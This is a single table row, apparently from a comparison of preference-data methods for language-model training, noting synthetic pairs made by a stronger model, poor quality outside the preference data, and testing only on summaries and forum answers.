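| Synthetic pairs for the new kind of text | A stronger model and some prompts | Poor quality outside the preference data | No, only on summaries and forum answers |
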